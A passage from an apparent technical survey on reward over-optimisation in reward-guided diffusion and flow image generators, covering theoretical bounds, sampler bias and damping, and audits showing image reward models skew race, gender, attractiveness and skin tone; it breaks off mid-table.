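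The outputs will usually fall short of a. Yuan and colleagues bound the shortfall, on average over the outputs, by a sum of three terms:

a − (average true reward) ≤ reward-estimation regret + on-support error + off-support error

The first term is the cost of the wrong reward model. It has the form

√(Tr(Σ̂⁻¹ · Σₐ)) · O(√(d · log n / n))

where n is the number of labelled examples and d is the number of directions in which the data really vary. The second factor is the usual statistical error, which shrinks as labels accumulate. The first factor measures distribution shift. Σ̂ describes how widely the labelled examples spread in each direction, with a small regularisation term, and Σₐ describes the same for the outputs the user has asked for. If the request pushes outputs along a direction in which the labelled examples hardly vary, this factor is large. Given enough labels, it grows at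 most roughly in proportion to a once a is large. So the same reward model, with the same average error on its training data, does more harm the more ambitious the request.

The on-support error arises because, even among realistic outputs, the trained diffusion model does not exactly reproduce the distribution that the request defines. The error shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the amount of unlabelled data. When the covariance of the underlying variables is known, the bound on this error grows in proportion to a while a is below d, and to a² beyond that.

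The off-support error covers outputs outside the realistic region, such as proteins that don't fold or images that no longer look like photographs. In the analysis, the penalty for these outputs increases with their distance from that region. A better reward model reduces only the first term. The other two come from the generator and would remain even if the labels were perfect.

The result holds under the assumptions that the data lie on a flat subspace, the true reward is linear within it, and the underlying variables are normally distributed. Real images satisfy none of these. Yuan and colleagues extend the analysis to neural networks, with bounds that depend on how smooth the reward is and become much weaker as d grows. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance*, point out that the original analysis handles only a single-number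 reward in a partly parametric setting and does not cover classifier-free guidance, the most common way of training such models. They supply bounds for that case under smoothness assumptions. Both sets of results are upper bounds on how bad the outcome can be, so they don't show that a particular model will over-optimise.

Yuan and colleagues tested the predicted pattern in two experiments. In a simulation, the data lay in a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space. As the requested reward increased, the average reward of the outputs at first followed it closely, then fell as the outputs drifted out of the realistic subspace.

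The second experiment is closer to practice, because it steered Stable Diffusion with the gradient of a reward model and left its weights unchanged. The true reward was an image classifier with random weights in its last layer, which happened to favour colourful natural scenes over dull ones. The reward model was trained on noisy versions of the true scores for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The experiment then generated 100 images for each of 25 combinations of target reward and guidance strength. Higher targets raised the predicted reward and widened the gap between predicted and true reward. The images became more vivid and, at the highest targets, visibly worse. Part of that gap probably comes from training on thumbnails and then scoring full-size generated images, a bigger shift than most image reward models face. Still, the true reward could be computed exactly for any image,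 so the gap doesn't depend on human judgement.

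## Analysis: how an approximate sampler over-optimises a correct reward

Gradient guidance, unlike best-of-N, depends on an estimate of the value of each unfinished state. Dandapanthula and Boffi analysed the effect of this estimate with a correct reward, an exact network and vanishingly small steps. They found that guided samples can still have higher reward, and be further from the base model, than samples from the reward-tilted distribution.

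In their notation, time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished output X₁). Exact guidance adds a multiple of this gradient to the sampler's velocity:

∇ log E[exp(λ r(X₁)) | Xₜ = x]

The logarithm here is λ times the soft value. In practice the sampler completes k outputs from the current state, each with fresh noise, and uses

∇ log [(1/k) · Σᵢ exp(λ r(X₁⁽ⁱ⁾))]

Every completion takes compute, so k is small and often 1.

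### Why a few samples give the wrong gradient

The average of k samples is an unbiased estimate of the expectation, but the logarithm of that average is, on average, too low an estimate of the expectation's logarithm. This is because the logarithm is concave, so an average below the expectation lowers the result more than an average the same distance above raises it. With k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving λ r(X₁). For the state with a soft value of 1.43 in the earlier example, one-sample estimates average 1.

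Guidance follows the gradient, so the damage depends on how this bias varies from state to state. Suppose the reward falls with the squared distance from a peak. If a state's likely outputs lie far from the peak, the exact value gives extra weight to completions that happen to land nearer, because later steps can still steer towards them. One-sample guidance leaves out those later corrections. At each step it pushes as if the current forecast were final, so the total push is too large.

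Smaller steps don't remove the bias, because only the random errors of the individual draws cancel out over many steps. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, for each k, the sampler converges to its own definite flow, which approaches exact guidance only as k grows without limit.

### The Gaussian case

Let the base model's outputs be normal with variance v, in one dimension, and let the reward be r(x) = −(x − a)², with its peak at a. Multiplying a normal density by exp(−λ(x − a)²) gives another normal density, so the tilted distribution is easy to find. It depends on the product w = λv:

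- **Share of the distance to the peak that the mean moves:** 2w / (1 + 2w)
- **Share of the variance that remains:** 1 / (1 + 2w)

One-sample guidance also produces a normal distribution. Dandapanthula and Boffi solve its equations and get

- **Share of the distance moved:** √(πw) · e⁻ʷ · erfi(√w)
- **Share of the variance that remains:** e⁻²ʷ

where erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z.

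| w = λv | Mean moves, exact | Mean moves, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.018 |

The two almost agree under weak guidance. The one-sample mean passes the peak at w ≈ 0.85 and is 28% beyond it at w = 2. The loss of variance is more serious because it is exponential in w.

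If the peak is two standard deviations from the base mean and w = 1, the average squared distance from the peak is 5v without guidance, 0.78v under exact tilting and 0.16v under one-sample guidance. The reward is correct, so the one-sample outputs are the best of the three by the user's own measure. But their KL divergence from the base model is 2.9 nats, against 1.1 for exact tilting, and under the weighting that λ sets, the extra reward doesn't make up for the extra drift. "Over-optimisation" therefore means something milder here than in the previous section, where the true reward fell.

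Lowering λ brings the samples fairly close to the tilted distribution in this example, although Dandapanthula and Boffi note that no smaller constant reproduces it exactly. With λ cut to 44% of its value, one-sample guidance gives the correct mean and leaves 0.41 of the variance, compared with the correct 0.33. A single constant does worse when the base distribution is much wider in some directions than in others.

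The result also applies to the most common shortcut, which scores the averaged prediction of the finished output. For a quadratic reward and a Gaussian base, this score differs from the average score only by the variance of the possible outputs. That variance is the same for every state at a given time, so the two scores have the same gradient. Flow map reward guidance, the method of *How to Guide Your Flow*, scores the single output that the unguided flow would reach. The mean of its samples never passes the reward's peak, but at λ = v = 1 only 0.2% of the variance remains.

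The direction of the bias depends on the shape of the reward. One-sample guidance overshoots when the reward has a peak. It is exact when the reward is linear and the base distribution is Gaussian, as *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) points out. The same calculation shows that it is too weak when the reward curves upwards.

All these formulas assume a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds enough noise during sampling to make the output independent of the starting noise. The required noise is unbounded near t = 0, so practical samplers use less. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that using less noise causes an error of the opposite sign: the mean moves too little and too much variance remains. Real samplers therefore probably overshoot by less than the table suggests.

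### Why more samples help so slowly

With k samples, the guidance is an average of the gradients at the k completions, weighted in proportion to exp(λ r). In the Gaussian case, each completion is the same predicted mean plus its own random displacement, so going from one sample to k changes the guidance only by a weighted average of k random displacements. In any one direction, this average can't exceed the largest displacement, and the largest of k standard normal draws is at most √(2 log k) on average. Dandapanthula and Boffi follow this difference through the whole run and prove that an output made with k samples lies within a constant times √(log k) of the output that one-sample guidance makes from the same starting noise.

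The quantity √(2 log k) is about 2.0 for k = 8, 2.9 for k = 64 and 3.7 for k = 1,000. But the error that the extra samples have to correct grows in proportion to the distance from the peak, so they help least where guidance has to move samples furthest. If the distance doubles, log k may have to quadruple, which means raising k to its fourth power.

Extra samples can still improve the value estimate. For diffusion models over discrete tokens, *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) reports that the error in the estimated value fell steadily as the number of samples rose from 5 to 50, and was well below the error from scoring a single clean prediction. That experiment measured error in the value estimate, whereas the Gaussian bound concerns where the outputs end up.

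### Guidance cannot choose between distant modes

Many base models have several modes, meaning separate clusters of likely outputs. Exact guidance can pull a sample towards a distant mode if the reward there is high enough, but sampled guidance mostly can't, because completions from a given state usually land in the nearest mode and carry no information about the others.

Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for a simple case. The base distribution has two equal, symmetric modes, one centred on a positive number and the other on its negative. The reward is 0 for positive outputs and −R for negative ones. The probability of a positive output is then

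- **exact tilting:** 1 / (1 + exp(−λR))
- **guidance with any finite k:** 1/2
- **best-of-n over guided samples:** 1 − 2⁻ⁿ

Guidance has no effect because the reward is flat on both sides of the step. A small change in the state moves each completion slightly without changing its reward, so every gradient is zero. Best-of-n needs no gradient and fails only when all n samples are negative. In a simulation with λ = 5, a single guided sample was positive 50.2% of the time, the best of two 74.0% and the best of eight 99.6%, all close to the theoretical values.

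A flat reward is the extreme case. Guidance did shift samples towards the positive mode when the same simulation used a smooth bump inside that mode. Best-of-n doesn't reproduce the tilted distribution either, because the fraction of its samples that are positive approaches 1 as n grows, whatever the value of λR. At λR = 1, 73% of samples from the tilted distribution should be positive, but best-of-8 gives 99.6%. The two fractions agree when n is about λR / log 2, which is roughly seven at λR = 5.

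A different gradient estimate can detect a step in the reward because it does not differentiate the reward. It calculates how a change in the state would alter the probability of each completion, and gives more weight to completions with high reward. But it still estimates the gradient of a logarithm, and Takakura and colleagues found that it has a large bias even for a linear reward on a Gaussian, where the ordinary estimate has none.

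Their own method, steepest guidance, drops the logarithm and follows the gradient of the plain expected reward, which can be estimated without bias from a finite number of exact completions. For a smooth reward, one-sample guidance already follows this direction on average. The new target is therefore easier to estimate, but the method still departs from the tilted distribution. In Takakura and colleagues' two-mode test, it found the right mode but gave the wrong distribution, while a version with extra noise and a pull back towards the base model came close to the tilted one. They also used ImageReward to steer FLUX.1, a large text-to-image flow model, on a prompt for a portrait of a lion. The average score over 32 images rose from 0.05 to 1.66, compared with 0.92 for soft value-based decoding. Because ImageReward both steered and scored the images, these results show stronger optimisation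 but not necessarily better pictures.

### Reward damping

In the Gaussian case the bias has a simple form, and Dandapanthula and Boffi use it to correct the guidance. Given the state at time t, the finished output is normal with some mean m and variance σ²₁|ₜ. The exact expectation is then, up to a constant factor,

E[exp(−λ(X₁ − a)²)] ∝ exp(−λ(m − a)² / (1 + 2λσ²₁|ₜ))

One-sample guidance follows the gradient of −λ(m − a)² on average. The exact exponent is the same expression divided by 1 + 2λσ²₁|ₜ, so replacing λ with

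λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λσ²₁|ₜ), where σ²₁|ₜ = σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²)

makes one-sample guidance exact on average. Here σ² is the variance of the base model's outputs. With λ = σ² = 1, the schedule starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 halfway through and ends at 1. It holds back most at the beginning, when the output is still uncertain and many later steps remain to correct it.

Damping takes no extra compute, but it is exact only when the base is a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and the reward is quadratic. For a real image model, σ has to be tuned by hand. Damping also does not correct which mode a sample ends up in, because rescaling a zero gradient has no effect. In a two-dimensional test with a two-peaked reward, it only partly corrected the over-concentration.

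### The checkerboard and FLUX.1 tests

In the checkerboard test, the base model generated points spread evenly over 18 squares, and the reward was a smooth bump around one location. The tilted distribution is easy to sample exactly here by rejection, so Dandapanthula and Boffi could compare each method with exact samples, using 5,000 samples for each. The exact samples had a total variance of 0.46, against 1.93 for one-sample guidance and 1.40 with eight samples. The guided points were too spread out, the opposite of the single-Gaussian result, because many stayed in distant squares. Adding best-of-n and damping brought the samples much closer to the exact distribution.

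For FLUX.1, no one can draw from the tilted distribution, so the image tests can't show which method comes closer to it. Most of the evidence is a handful of prompts with four images per setting, judged by eye. One reward was blueness, the average blue level minus the red and green levels. Ordinary guidance gave flat blue pictures that lost the artist or the candles in the prompt, while damped guidance kept these subjects. Another reward was the brightness of a circle in the top right corner relative to the rest of the image. Ordinary guidance removed a welder to brighten the circle, and damped guidance did not. With ImageReward, ordinary guidance left out an archaeologist's brush, brightened only the lamps of a market, and did not produce the requested split scene above and below ground; damping improved all three results.

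The settings make these comparisons hard to interpret. The damped runs used λ = 100, usually with σ = 0.1, which gives a λₜ of 33 at the start and only 37 when t = 0.8. Ordinary guidance ran at a constant 100 or 50, with an extra baseline at 50 or 30. In most cases the damped run therefore used weaker guidance for most of the process, which may explain some of the improvement. The market prompt is an exception, because its σ of 0.05 gives an early λₜ of 67, above the 50 of ordinary guidance. Rewards like blueness also express only part of what the user wants, so at a high enough λ even exact tilting might remove the artist.

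One FLUX.1 test has numbers. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from a vision-language model asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly legible. The table gives that model's average probability of "yes", from 20 images per method:

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one sample | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
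| Guidance, eight samples | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, but a low proxy reward means the optimisation failed, which is a different problem. Damping scored 0.045 higher than no guidance, which is less than the ±0.074 uncertainty on the unguided average. Using eight samples looks much better than using one, but the eight-sample run used λ = 50 instead of 100. With best-of-16 selection, all four methods score about the same. Choosing the better of two unguided images gives 0.857 and takes slightly more computing time than generating one damped image.

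### Exact tilting can be computationally hard

For some rewards, there is almost certainly no efficient algorithm for sampling from the tilted distribution. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) assume exact access to the base model's score function and ask which rewards allow efficient sampling.

Linear rewards are tractable because the score function of the tilted distribution is the base model's score function at a shifted point, plus a constant vector. The ordinary sampler therefore works after a small change to its input. Rewards that curve upwards in a few directions are also tractable, because their tilted distributions are mixtures of linear tilts.

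Sampling can be intractable even when the reward curves downwards in just one direction. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The base model produces random strings of +1 and −1, where each entry assigns one number to a group. The reward is a large negative multiple of the squared difference between the two sums. If an equal split exists, more than 99% of the tilted distribution consists of equal splits, so a sampler that came close to this distribution would find one. Partition is NP-hard, so an efficient sampler would give efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which few computer scientists think possible.

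Moitra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs exponentially large numbers in the reward and doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of those numbers. It is also a worst-case result for a specially built base model. In the Gaussian example, a reward of the same shape gives a tilted distribution that can be written in one line. The theorem therefore rules out a general cure for sampler error, but it doesn't show that image models suffer from that error for this reason.

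*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), a follow-up by the same authors, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the distance that each output moves. The sampler draws an output from the base model and shifts it to the nearby point where the reward minus the penalty is highest. This makes downward-curving rewards tractable but some upward-curving ones hard. It also loses a safeguard that tilting provides, because shifting can create outputs that the base model would never produce.

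### How value errors reach the output

Errors in the value can come from predicting the finished output in one step, as well as from sampling few completions. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) examined such predictions for a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. The predictions were accurate at low noise, but at high noise the values derived from them were essentially random, even in this simple setting.

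Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, bound the effect of any such error on the outputs. Suppose λ times the reward always lies between −B and B, and a sampler reweights each step exactly according to its estimated values. Then

TV ≤ (e²ᴮ / 2) · √(Σₜ εₜ²)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the actual and ideal distributions assign to any event. The term εₜ² is the mean squared error of λ times the estimated value at step t, averaged over the states that the base model visits. The factor in front is 3.7 for B = 1 and about 11,000 for B = 5. To guarantee a distance below 0.1, the square root must be below 0.027 for B = 1 and below 0.00001 for B = 5. Real errors may do far less harm than the bound allows, but the bound provides no useful guarantee under strong guidance.

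*Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* bounds the error of ordinary gradient guidance when the user adds several rewards together. One term in the bound grows with the curvature of the exponentiated reward and with the uncertainty about the finished output, the same two quantities that cause the bias in the Gaussian case. Another term grows with the disagreement between the rewards' gradients, multiplied by G(G − 1) for G rewards. Going from two rewards to four at the same level of disagreement makes this term six times as large.

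Training a second score function can avoid the small-sample estimate. Jiao and colleagues train one on data reweighted by the reward, and use its difference from the original score function as guidance. They prove that this raises the expected reward, and that the result is stable under finite steps and imperfect score functions.

### Whether this bias is the origin of reward hacking

Dandapanthula and Boffi present the small-sample estimate as the origin of reward hacking in guided diffusion. Their Gaussian result shows that this estimate is enough to cause excessive drift. Earlier explanations relied on the complexity of neural reward models or on biases in how generative models learn, but the Gaussian example has neither.

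Best-of-N uses no value estimates but still over-optimises a mistaken reward, so errors in value estimates aren't a necessary cause of over-optimisation. The reward in the Gaussian example has no flaw, so the example doesn't show reward hacking in the narrower sense of earning a high score through a flaw in the reward model.

Correcting the sampler does not fix errors in the reward, and can increase their effect on the samples. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, suppose that the 1% of outputs that exploit it form a distant mode, and that the reward is flat within and around that mode. One-sample guidance then gets no signal towards these outputs and leaves their share near 1%, whereas exact tilting at λ = 1 raises it to 48%. Damping is less risky here because it only weakens the push within a mode.

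## What audits show reward models misjudge

The harm a strong sampler can do depends on which outputs the reward model overrates. Researchers look for these errors by checking how often the model's choices match people's and by running audits. In an audit, they change one feature of an image, such as the apparent race of the person in it, and measure how the score changes.

### Agreement with human choices

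HPDv2, the test set for HPS v2, has no images from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0. Ma and colleagues built HPDv3, which adds photographs and images from recent generators such as FLUX.1. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each scorer gave the higher score to the image people preferred.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
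| ImageReward | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The accuracy of the four older scorers fell by between 14 and 18 points from HPDv2 to HPDv3, leaving CLIP slightly below chance. HPSv3's accuracy fell by only 8.5 points, but its training data included comparisons from HPDv3.

Unfamiliar generators are only part of the explanation. Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP network on the same comparisons as HPSv3, but it reached only 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly less than HPSv2. The big gain came from switching to a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. A successor, *HPSv3++* (2026), reaches 86.7% on HPDv3 and 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, another set of human comparisons. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports 69.6% for PickScore on a further benchmark, excluding ties.

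General-purpose vision-language models can also act as judges. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the text-to-image pairs in two benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro matched people's choices in 73.1% of pairs on GenAI-Bench and 74.4% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, while GPT-4.1 matched them in 60.5% and 65.8%. Some of the misses on GenAI-Bench are due to errors in the benchmark, where *RubricRM* (2026) reports wrong labels and mismatched images.

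Human agreement limits how high these figures can go, but a model can score above the average agreement between annotators. Ma and colleagues report that HPDv3's annotators agree 76.5% of the time on average. *HPSv3++* exceeds that by ten points, which is possible because many people judged each pair and the majority's choice is easier to predict than one person's. If two annotators agree on 76.5% of pairs, and all pairs are equally hard, each annotator sides with the majority about 86% of the time. The 76.5% may measure something slightly different, though, because Ma and colleagues put agreement for HPDv2 at 59.9%, far below the 78.1% that Wu and colleagues report.

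For video, *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that five annotators agreed 54.7% of the time when comparing two clips, and 77.3% when judging whether a single clip passed or failed. On clips from unfamiliar generators, its reward model's accuracy on match with the prompt fell from 79.0% to 60.3%, but its accuracy on implausible physics and deformed bodies rose slightly, from 78.5% to 80.1%. For images, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used best-of-N with four generators and found that a reward model that ranked near the top with one generator could rank in the middle with another.

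Accuracy also falls when the judging task changes. *DyCoRM* (2026) reports that specialised image scorers predict overall preference well but do much worse when comparing images on one named criterion. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares four reward models with human ratings of Southeast Asian images. On 500 random pairs, ImageReward gave the better-rated image the higher score only 39.4% of the time, and the best of the four did so 46.6% of the time. Random pairs are a hard test because reward scores are not meant for comparing images of different subjects, but this difficulty should push accuracy towards 50%, and ImageReward's result is well below that.

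### How noise optimisation changes the people in an image

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how optimising an image for a higher reward score changes the people in it. They ran ReNO, which optimises the input noise of one-step generators, for 100 steps on SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α, using one reward model at a time.

The first test was for sexualised images. About 500 prompts asked for full-body photos of people in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza, and varied the person's gender and race. Freepik's image classifier rated each picture at one of four levels, from neutral to high, and Abdel Magid and colleagues counted everything above neutral as "not safe for work". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of such images by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones, averaged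 over the three generators. With PixArt-α, the increase reached 25 points.

The count includes images at the lowest level above neutral, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the pictures became explicit. A classifier that flags women's bodies more readily than men's would also exaggerate the gap, but a second measure makes it unlikely that such a bias explains all of it. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a segmentation tool to measure how much of the visible person was bare body skin, and under PickScore this share grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The tool only labels pixels as skin, hair, clothing and so on, so this result doesn't depend on how the Freepik classifier rates sexual content.

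The second test used prompts for 15 occupations that mention neither race nor gender, such as a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. Image generators tend to produce much the same kind of person for such prompts, so Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that gave, say, a Black female doctor. They then ran ReNO from that noise and compared the person's apparent race and gender before and after. With HPSv2 as the reward, 89.2% of the images of non-White people became images that a classifier labelled White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. For Black subjects alone, the figure was over 80% for both HPSv2 and ImageReward. Images of White people nearly always stayed White. More than 39% of female subjects also became male with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

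When Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the optimiser in reverse, to lower the score, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward, more of the other subjects became Black. This answers an objection about the starting noise. The search moves the noise to unusual values, where the generator makes people it would rarely make by itself, so any further change might return the image to the default. But such a return would not depend on whether the optimiser was raising or lowering the score.

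The classifier is a bigger problem. Abdel Magid and colleagues took portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender, and averaged the portraits' CLIP vectors for each of eight groups. They then gave each generated image the label of the nearest average. A CLIP vector reflects the whole picture, including lighting and style, which noise optimisation also changes. A brighter, more polished picture could therefore move closer to the White average even if the face stayed the same. The classifier also isn't independent of the experiment, since HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP model and the search for starting noise used CLIP too. Abdel Magid and colleagues treat the labels as a measure of perceived similarity, and the direction of the drift is credible because their example images show people whose appearance plainly changes. But a different classifier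 might well give a different figure from 89.2%.

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether the scores themselves differ between groups by scoring three existing collections of matched images, which vary the person's race or gender and are otherwise roughly the same. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked Black people lowest. VQAScore, a scorer based on a model that answers questions about images, ranked White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

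The largest gender gaps came from prompts that name an occupation. Men tended to score higher for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and women for jobs held mostly by women. However, men also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, while women did not score higher for jobs held mostly by men. The effect was weaker in a collection whose images show uniforms and workplaces, so gender probably affects scores more when the image has few other clues about the job.

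This scoring test uses neither an optimiser nor the CLIP-based race labels, so its results apply directly to best-of-N. If the candidates for "a doctor" include both men and women, a gender gap in the scores affects which picture the user receives. The matching is imperfect, however, because images in a set can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

### Raters who share the bias

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) looked for a bias toward attractive faces in people's choices as well as in the reward models. Forty-seven participants each ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, either by image quality or by aesthetic preference, and then rated how attractive each face was. They believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs.

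Mannering and colleagues compared only the two photographs in each set, so that flaws in generated faces could not explain the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. They did so even when asked to judge image quality (p = 0.0018), though the effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

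The bias can be large enough to reverse a comparison between photographs and generated images. Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard comparing less attractive photographs with more attractive generated faces. The generated faces led by 124 rating points, which corresponds to winning about two in three comparisons. When the photographs were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller in that test.

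For the reward models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs of faces and used a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time, to produce 16,000 edited versions covering 40 attributes. They then correlated the strength of each edit with the score. For attractiveness the correlations were

- **HPSv2.1** (a later release of HPSv2): 0.68
- **PickScore:** 0.64
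- **HPSv3:** 0.52
- **MPS** (another scorer trained on human preferences): 0.49
- **ImageReward:** 0.30

In all of these except ImageReward, attractiveness had the strongest correlation of the 40 attributes. It wasn't among the top five for CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor, which suggests that the bias comes from training on preferences. The instructions to annotators may matter too, since those for ImageReward put the least weight on personal taste. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each face, ImageReward's correlation disappeared, and the others mostly weakened.

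A correlation measures how consistently the score changes with the edit, but not by how much. The edits may also have changed other things, such as apparent age or image quality. HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness was 0.35 in each of two separate collections of unedited photographs. Mannering and colleagues also measured this correlation on images from five generators, scoring each image with the prompt that had produced it. It ranged from 0.09 for FLUX.2 to 0.35 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

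Best-of-N selection turns even these modest correlations into a visible shift in attractiveness. If score and attractiveness are jointly normal, it raises average attractiveness, measured in standard deviations, by the correlation times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For N = 100, that maximum is 2.51, so attractiveness rises by 0.35 × 2.51 = 0.88 standard deviations for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 0.23 for FLUX.2.

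Noise optimisation can go much further. Mannering and colleagues gave PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1. A classifier that rates attractiveness from 0 to 1 gave the images an average of 0.15 before optimisation and 0.87 after it. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images had moved away from the prompt. The exact attractiveness ratings are uncertain, because the classifier was trained on photographs and gets 81% of yes-or-no labels right on them. But an error of that size is unlikely to produce such a large change. With SDXL-Turbo, the average attractiveness rating rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

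In a smaller run with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and most faces whose apparent age changed became younger. Abdel Magid and colleagues, however, saw many women become men under ImageReward and CLIP. The experiments differ in the reward model, the prompts and how they chose the starting noise, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to claim that reward models as a group favour one gender.

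The accuracy tests can't detect the attractiveness bias, because the people whose choices count as correct share it. A reward model that copied their choices perfectly would score 100% and keep the whole bias, while one that ignored attractiveness would lose accuracy. Combining several models trained on such choices would not remove the bias either. Some biases have other sources. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports that two reward models trained on the same preference data distorted a fine-tuned generator in different ways, and attributes the difference to their network designs and pretraining.

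Mannering and colleagues also tried correcting the scores afterwards by subtracting a multiple of the predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction needs a separate attractiveness predictor, whose own biases then enter the score, and it can only correct a bias that is already known.

### Skin tone in synthetic and real faces

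Matched image sets and edited faces may differ in more than the intended attribute. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, avoided much of this problem by changing only the lightness of the skin pixels, in three steps darker and three steps lighter. The audit used the neutral prompt "a photo" and covered 210 real photographs and 54 faces generated with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

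On the generated faces, the LAION aesthetic predictor scored darker skin higher than lighter skin. On real faces, it gave the unaltered photograph close to its highest score and gave lower scores when the skin was made lighter or darker, though it slightly favoured lighter skin.

Xu also simulated best-of-4 selection and subtracted the average shift from choosing at random. The results are in degrees on a dermatological scale, where negative values mean darker skin:

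| Scorer | Shift on generated faces | Shift on real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

The LAION predictor's large shift on synthetic faces was the only one that vanished on real faces. PickScore's shrank, HPSv2's reversed, and ImageReward had no clear shift on synthetic faces. Xu therefore concludes that results from synthetic faces don't carry over to real ones, but does not claim that the scorers are unbiased.

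To check whether the penalty is related to skin, Xu applied the same change in lightness to the rest of the photograph. The penalty from the LAION predictor and PickScore was about as large as before, so both seem to penalise departures from the original image, which Xu calls a fidelity preference. But PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, which doesn't fit that description and is a flaw that an optimiser could exploit. HPSv2 and ImageReward didn't show a consistent preference for the original either.

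HPSv2 and the LAION predictor use different scales, so the raw sizes of their responses to skin lightness are not directly comparable. Xu treats HPSv2's response as negligible because it is far smaller than the LAION predictor's. But LAION scores run from 1 to 10, whereas Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv2.1 scores for a single prompt typically vary by only 0.01 to 0.02. On real faces, the difference between the effects of lightening and darkening was 0.0022 for HPSv2, about a tenth to a fifth of that spread. This may explain how the selected images could shift by 4.3° when the difference in scores was so small.

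Xu's results conflict less with those of Abdel Magid and colleagues than the title of Xu's paper suggests. Abdel Magid and colleagues used matched images that change a person's whole appearance, including hair and facial features, while Xu's edits change one property and leave the person recognisably the same. Xu says that the audit neither confirms nor refutes their findings. The large effect that vanished was in the LAION predictor, whereas the strongest racial rankings came from HPSv2 and ImageReward. For HPSv2, the shift on real faces favours lighter skin, as those rankings do. For ImageReward, the two audits differ, which could mean that its preference depends on features other than skin tone, or that the matched images differ in ways unrelated to race.

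Xu's result casts doubt on how far score gaps measured on generated faces reflect a general preference of the scorer. For reward-guided sampling, however, generated faces are the relevant case. If the LAION predictor scores darker faces higher because of how SDXL renders skin, guidance with that predictor will tend to darken SDXL's faces, regardless of how it scores photographs. An audit on real faces can show whether a preference is general, but not how guidance will affect a particular generator's samples.

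### Images that are meant to be unattractive

Some users want pictures that most people would not call beautiful. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 image captions to ask for qualities that annotation guidelines normally list as faults, such as poor lighting or a lack of detail. Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Each scorer was then tested on picking the image that better fitted the rewritten caption. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and its ratings agreed closely with people's.

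| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
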